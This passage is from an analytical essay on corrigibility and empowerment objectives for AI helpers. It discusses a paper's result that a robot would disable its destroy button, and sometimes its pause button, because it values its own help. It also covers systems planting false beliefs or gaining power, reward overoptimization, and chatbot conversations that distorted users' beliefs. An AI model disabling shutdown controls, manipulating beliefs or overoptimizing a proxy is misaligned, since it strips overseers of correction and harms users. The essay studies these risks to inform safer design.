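He thinks a system that cooperates only because it shares the person's long-term values, as in assistance games, leaves less room for error. If it infers those values slightly wrongly, it and the person become adversaries. This fits the second premise. But the system he proposes acts on the person's short-term preferences, including the preference that it turn off when they press the button, rather than maximizing empowerment. He argues that a system can predict this without a very accurate model of the person. His argument still relies on inferring what someone wants, though only in fairly easy matters, so it doesn't carry over unchanged to a goal-agnostic helper.

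Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal." He sets aside how reliable a learned predictor would be, and accepts that some small changes to a system would take it out of the basin. The sign error in Carey's example, which made a faulty system ignore every order, was one such change.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) describes a version of corrigibility by Max Harms that is closer to empowerment, in which the AI's final goal is to empower the person in charge without manipulating them. Gillen doubts that any version based on repeated testing and fixing will work. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders soon find and fix the leaks, and after that their tests find nothing wrong. But to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they would need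 a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

Gillen argues that engineers have no good theory of how an AI system will have changed by the time it has helped with ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training it on examples of its bad behavior may stop the behavior but leave the cause in place, and engineers would then lose their evidence of that cause. Even a cooperative system may be unable to warn them, because it too has to guess how it will behave later. He concludes that this approach is "near guaranteed to fail," but acknowledges that his method, imagining flaws that tests would miss, can overstate the risk.

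His objection is strongest for systems that change a lot between testing and use. A helper that controls the same four locks for years still works in conditions like those it was tested in, so its owners can probably rely on testing it and fixing the failures they find.

### What a person needs in order to correct a helper

Suppose a button in the hall lets the person reopen any door the helper has locked. If all four doors are open, the person can reach four rooms with or without the button. A helper whose state description records only the person's room scores the hall at 2 bits either way, so it has no reason to keep the button working. The button protects the person against the helper's mistakes, but it raises the score only if the helper predicts that it will make mistakes or the designers count "the helper has stopped" as an outcome.

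The correction also has to happen within the helper's horizon. If people usually take a month to discover a mistake and the helper looks a week ahead, its score doesn't include their ability to reverse it.

Finally, people have to be able to use the control. The original formula for empowerment assumes the best possible choice of actions, so it gives a stop button the same value whether everyone or nobody knows about it. Effective empowerment instead depends on what people usually do, so it undervalues an emergency button that they rarely press. A button pressed once in 1,000 steps can add at most about 0.011 bits.

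### A measure built from attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid such problems by measuring which goals a person would actually attain. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, builds the measure in stages.

It starts with a single goal $g$, such as being in the study. The capability $C_g$ is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they had it, with a small deduction for each step of delay. The calculation uses a model of how people act, including their mistakes. The person's power in bits is then

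$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Two goals that the person can attain for certain give one bit, while four goals that they would attain half the time give zero bits.

Suppose a person with $\beta = 2$ is in a hall with many rooms, and the helper decides how many doors to open. Ignoring delay, the two measures give these scores:

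| Open doors | Chance of entering the right room, if it is open | Empowerment | Power as Heitzig and Potham measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 2 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 bits | −1.05 bits |

Empowerment always increases with the number of doors, but the new measure peaks at about six, because this person makes too many mistakes when there are more. Heitzig and Potham prove that the best number of doors is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$.

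The next stage combines the power $I_h$ of every person $h$:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

People with little power contribute the largest terms to this sum, and someone with enormous power contributes almost nothing. The number $\xi$ sets how much more weight the least powerful people get. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have two options each, no gain for one can make up for leaving the other with only one option. This protection fails in larger groups. If two other people each go from two options to more than four, the total rises even though a third person drops from two options to one. To keep the gains of a million other people from outweighing that one person's loss, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

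The measure then adds up power over future moments and uncertain outcomes, again giving extra weight to the bad ones. The system chooses each action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power expected after the action, in bits. If $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want the system to maximize fully, because the action with the highest score may be one where the model is wrong or the measure leaves something out.

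### What they prove and what they expect

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham listed behaviors their results suggested such a system would show, including that it would "not disempower humans (by definition)." The 2026 list leaves that item out and presents the rest as hypotheses. The change seems right, since the definition guarantees nothing if the system's model is wrong.

The 2026 paper has ten propositions. Six derive the formulas from basic requirements or relate them to ordinary empowerment, and four concern very simple situations. One of those four shows that a system that can bind itself will commit in advance to how it will act, because a person can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect, but do not prove, that the system would follow social norms and usually divide resources equally. They expect some less welcome behavior too. The system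 might gain more power for itself than for people, or give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would make them coordinate badly.

The proposition most relevant to correction is about a robot that can disable its pause button, its destroy button, or both. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if they used it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use it too often or considers its own help too valuable. In the paper's numerical example, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100, and the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects to be paused less than about one time in eleven.

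That calculation appears to use the number of bits where the paper's formulas require 2 raised to that number. A working pause button adds one bit, which halves the person's term in the sum, but a pause multiplies the term by $2^d$ if the help is worth $d$ bits. With $\xi$ and the similar parameters set to 1, the robot leaves the button working only if the probability of a pause is

$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^{d}-1)}$$

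where $\gamma$ is the robot's discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 14% if the help is worth 3 bits, but only 0.1% if it is worth 10. And if pausing the robot isn't among the person's possible goals, so that the button adds no bit of its own, the robot disables it whenever it expects the person to use it at all.

So the more useful the robot estimates its help to be, the less reason it has to allow a pause. This is dangerous if the estimate is too high, because people then most need the pause button. An appendix to the paper suggests making the system assume that it may become corrupted and start working against people. That assumption would give it a reason to keep such controls, as uncertainty does for a reward learner in the off-switch game. The appendix doesn't calculate how probable the system would have to think corruption is for this to work.

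Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes accepting correction a separate part of the objective. Its five terms cover deference, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi ranks them so that no gain in a lower term can make up for a loss in a higher one. He proves that this gives exact corrigibility in a single round of the off-switch game, even if the players can't observe everything. A robot with this design wouldn't disable the pause button to make itself more useful, but the designers still have to define each term correctly.

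Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends heavily on its model of people. The system must predict how a person would act for every goal they might have, though it doesn't guess which goal they do have. Reward inference uses the same kind of model to infer a person's goal from their actions, so a mistake in the model can harm people under either approach.

For example, suppose the helper assumes $\beta = 2$ in a hall with 100 rooms, so it opens six doors. If the person's real $\beta$ is 8, they would find the right room 97% of the time with every door open, but only about 6% of the time with six open, assuming they are equally likely to want any of the rooms. A helper using the original empowerment formula would have opened all 100.

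### Pressure on whatever the measure omits

Heitzig and Potham cite Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) on the danger of maximizing an incomplete measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled a system whose objective covers only some of the things a person values, when all of those things compete for limited resources. They found conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad for the person. They also found that letting the person update the objective over time can improve results, which supports the correction argument.

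Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) measured a related effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As they optimized a model harder against a learned reward, its score on a separate reference standard first rose and then fell.

The same thing can happen with a measure of options. Suppose a helper divides 100 hours a month between activities that give the person new options, which its measure counts, and time alone, which it doesn't. The value to the person is the product of the two amounts of time. Moving from an even split to 99 hours of activities and one hour alone cuts that value from 2,500 to 99, a loss of 96%. The helper's score, the logarithm of the hours it counts, rises by just under one bit.

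Softer maximization reduces the damage. If the helper can choose any split and $\beta_r = 5$, the person gets about 14 hours alone on average. But in any month there is still a 6% chance that they get less than one hour, so the chance of at least one such month in a year is about even. The person can recover from a bad month, but if a single such choice were permanent, softer maximization would only delay the harm.

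The right amount of softness also depends on how many actions the system can choose from. With $\beta_r = 5$, if the system has one good action and 1,000 others that are each one bit worse, it picks the good one only 3% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes a $\beta_r$ of about 13, or about 23 with a million worse actions. A more capable system usually has more actions, so its designers would have to make it maximize harder to keep it useful, and it would then be more likely to sacrifice whatever the measure omits.

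### Rare failures and many tasks

A helper with a 0.1% chance of failure on each task seems safe. But if failures are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without one is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

For a 99% chance of no failure in 1,000 tasks, it would have to fail less than about once in 100,000.

Correction keeps some failures from becoming permanent. If people catch and reverse 90% of failures, the chance of no permanent failure in 1,000 tasks rises from 37% to 90%. If they catch half, it rises only to 61%. Even catching 90% isn't enough over a million tasks, because about 100 permanent failures would remain.

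The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful when many helpers are copies of the same system. If 10,000 homes use a helper with the same wrong assumption about stairs, it may fail in many of them on the same day. People can more easily notice a failure that happens everywhere at once, but they have less chance to learn from a failure in one home before it happens in others.

A mild failure that happens every time, like the small delay in Du and colleagues' grid, can also add up to a greater loss than a rare, severe one. Wasting one minute on each of 1,000 tasks loses 1,000 minutes, while a 0.1% chance per task of losing an eight-hour day loses 480 minutes on average.

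### Losses nobody notices

Blocking 1% of a person's options reduces their empowerment by only 0.0145 bits, but blocking 1% of the remaining options 69 times eliminates half of them. A rule that allows any single loss below 0.02 bits would permit every step. Heitzig and Potham mention a constraint that would prevent this by requiring that long-term power never fall below its starting level, but they warn that the system may be unable to satisfy it. The constraint also wouldn't prevent losses that the measure of power doesn't include.

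*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that AI systems could gradually outcompete people in work and culture across whole societies, until people no longer have important roles in the economy and other institutions. People would then be less able to keep those institutions in line with human values.

A measure of individual power can overlook this kind of loss. Suppose a million and one people vote on a yes-or-no question, and a system replaces the vote with a coin toss. Together, the voters lose all control over the result. But Heitzig and Potham's measure averages over everything the other voters might want, so one vote decides the result only about once in 1,250 times. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, each person's measured power falls by 0.0023 bits, and the combined total falls by the same amount. In a building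 with 600 rooms, giving everyone access to one more room would outweigh this loss. Heitzig and Potham note that one could measure the power of groups too, but their objective doesn't do this.

Sharma and colleagues looked for losses on a smaller scale in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025. (The lead authors work at Anthropic, and two of their coauthors also wrote the argument about societies with Kulveit.) They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own or acts against their own values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without having fewer options. Someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates their view could still have written their own, so their empowerment in bits may not have changed.

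The researchers used language models to rate each conversation for its potential to disempower the user. Severe potential was rare. The most common form, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

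The results are less encouraging about whether people notice. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some acted on them by ending relationships or sending hostile messages, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of about 50, users sent messages that Claude had drafted and often regretted it right away. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases, so these cases don't show what share of people notice.

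Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If developers use these ratings to improve the next version, they may make it more disempowering. The data don't show why users liked these exchanges, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may want to defer. The study mostly measured potential harm, and Anthropic didn't train the chatbot to maximize empowerment, so the study is not direct evidence of how an empowerment helper would behave. But it weakens the assumption that people who can correct a system will know when to do so.

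### Tools, agents and irreversible actions

How much correction protects people depends on how often they can reverse a failure. Suppose three systems each fail in 0.1% of tasks, and people catch and reverse different shares of those failures. The shares below are only illustrative:

| System | Failures that people catch and reverse | Tasks before the chance of a lasting failure reaches 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
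| A narrow tool whose output people check | 99.9% | About 10,000 |
| A long-running agent with occasional checks | 90% | About 100 |
| A system whose actions nobody can reverse | None | About 10 |

It is reasonable to think milder failure is enough for a narrow tool with reversible output, such as a coding assistant that suggests a few lines. But much of the safety comes from the programmer's ability to notice and delete bad suggestions, which would also limit the harm from a reward-inference helper. People still need to watch for bugs that look right, since those can affect more than the programmer's own work.

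Whether milder failure is enough for a long-running agent depends on how much the agent does between checks. If someone checks every 1,000 steps and a mistake is equally likely at any step, the agent will take about 500 more steps on average between the mistake and the next check. Those steps may all rely on the mistake, so an error that would have taken a minute to undo at first can take a day. An empowerment objective could help by giving the agent a reason to keep backups and avoid closing off alternatives, but only if the agent's model includes the person's ability to return to an earlier state, and if the agent doesn't disable the pause button because it considers its work too valuable. The person also needs a record of the agent's actions that they can read in the time they have.

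Failing more mildly on average isn't enough for systems that can take irreversible actions. An agent that deletes the only copy of someone's medical records has made a permanent mistake, even if it leaves that person thousands of other options. The same is true if the harm falls on a bystander who has no access to the controls. Designers would need a limit on the worst case that still holds when the system's model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham's propositions don't provide one, because they take the model as given. Until someone finds such a limit, it is safer to prevent the system from taking irreversible actions on its own, for example by requiring approval from a person who can check the facts independently. A helper that infers rewards would need such a rule just as much.
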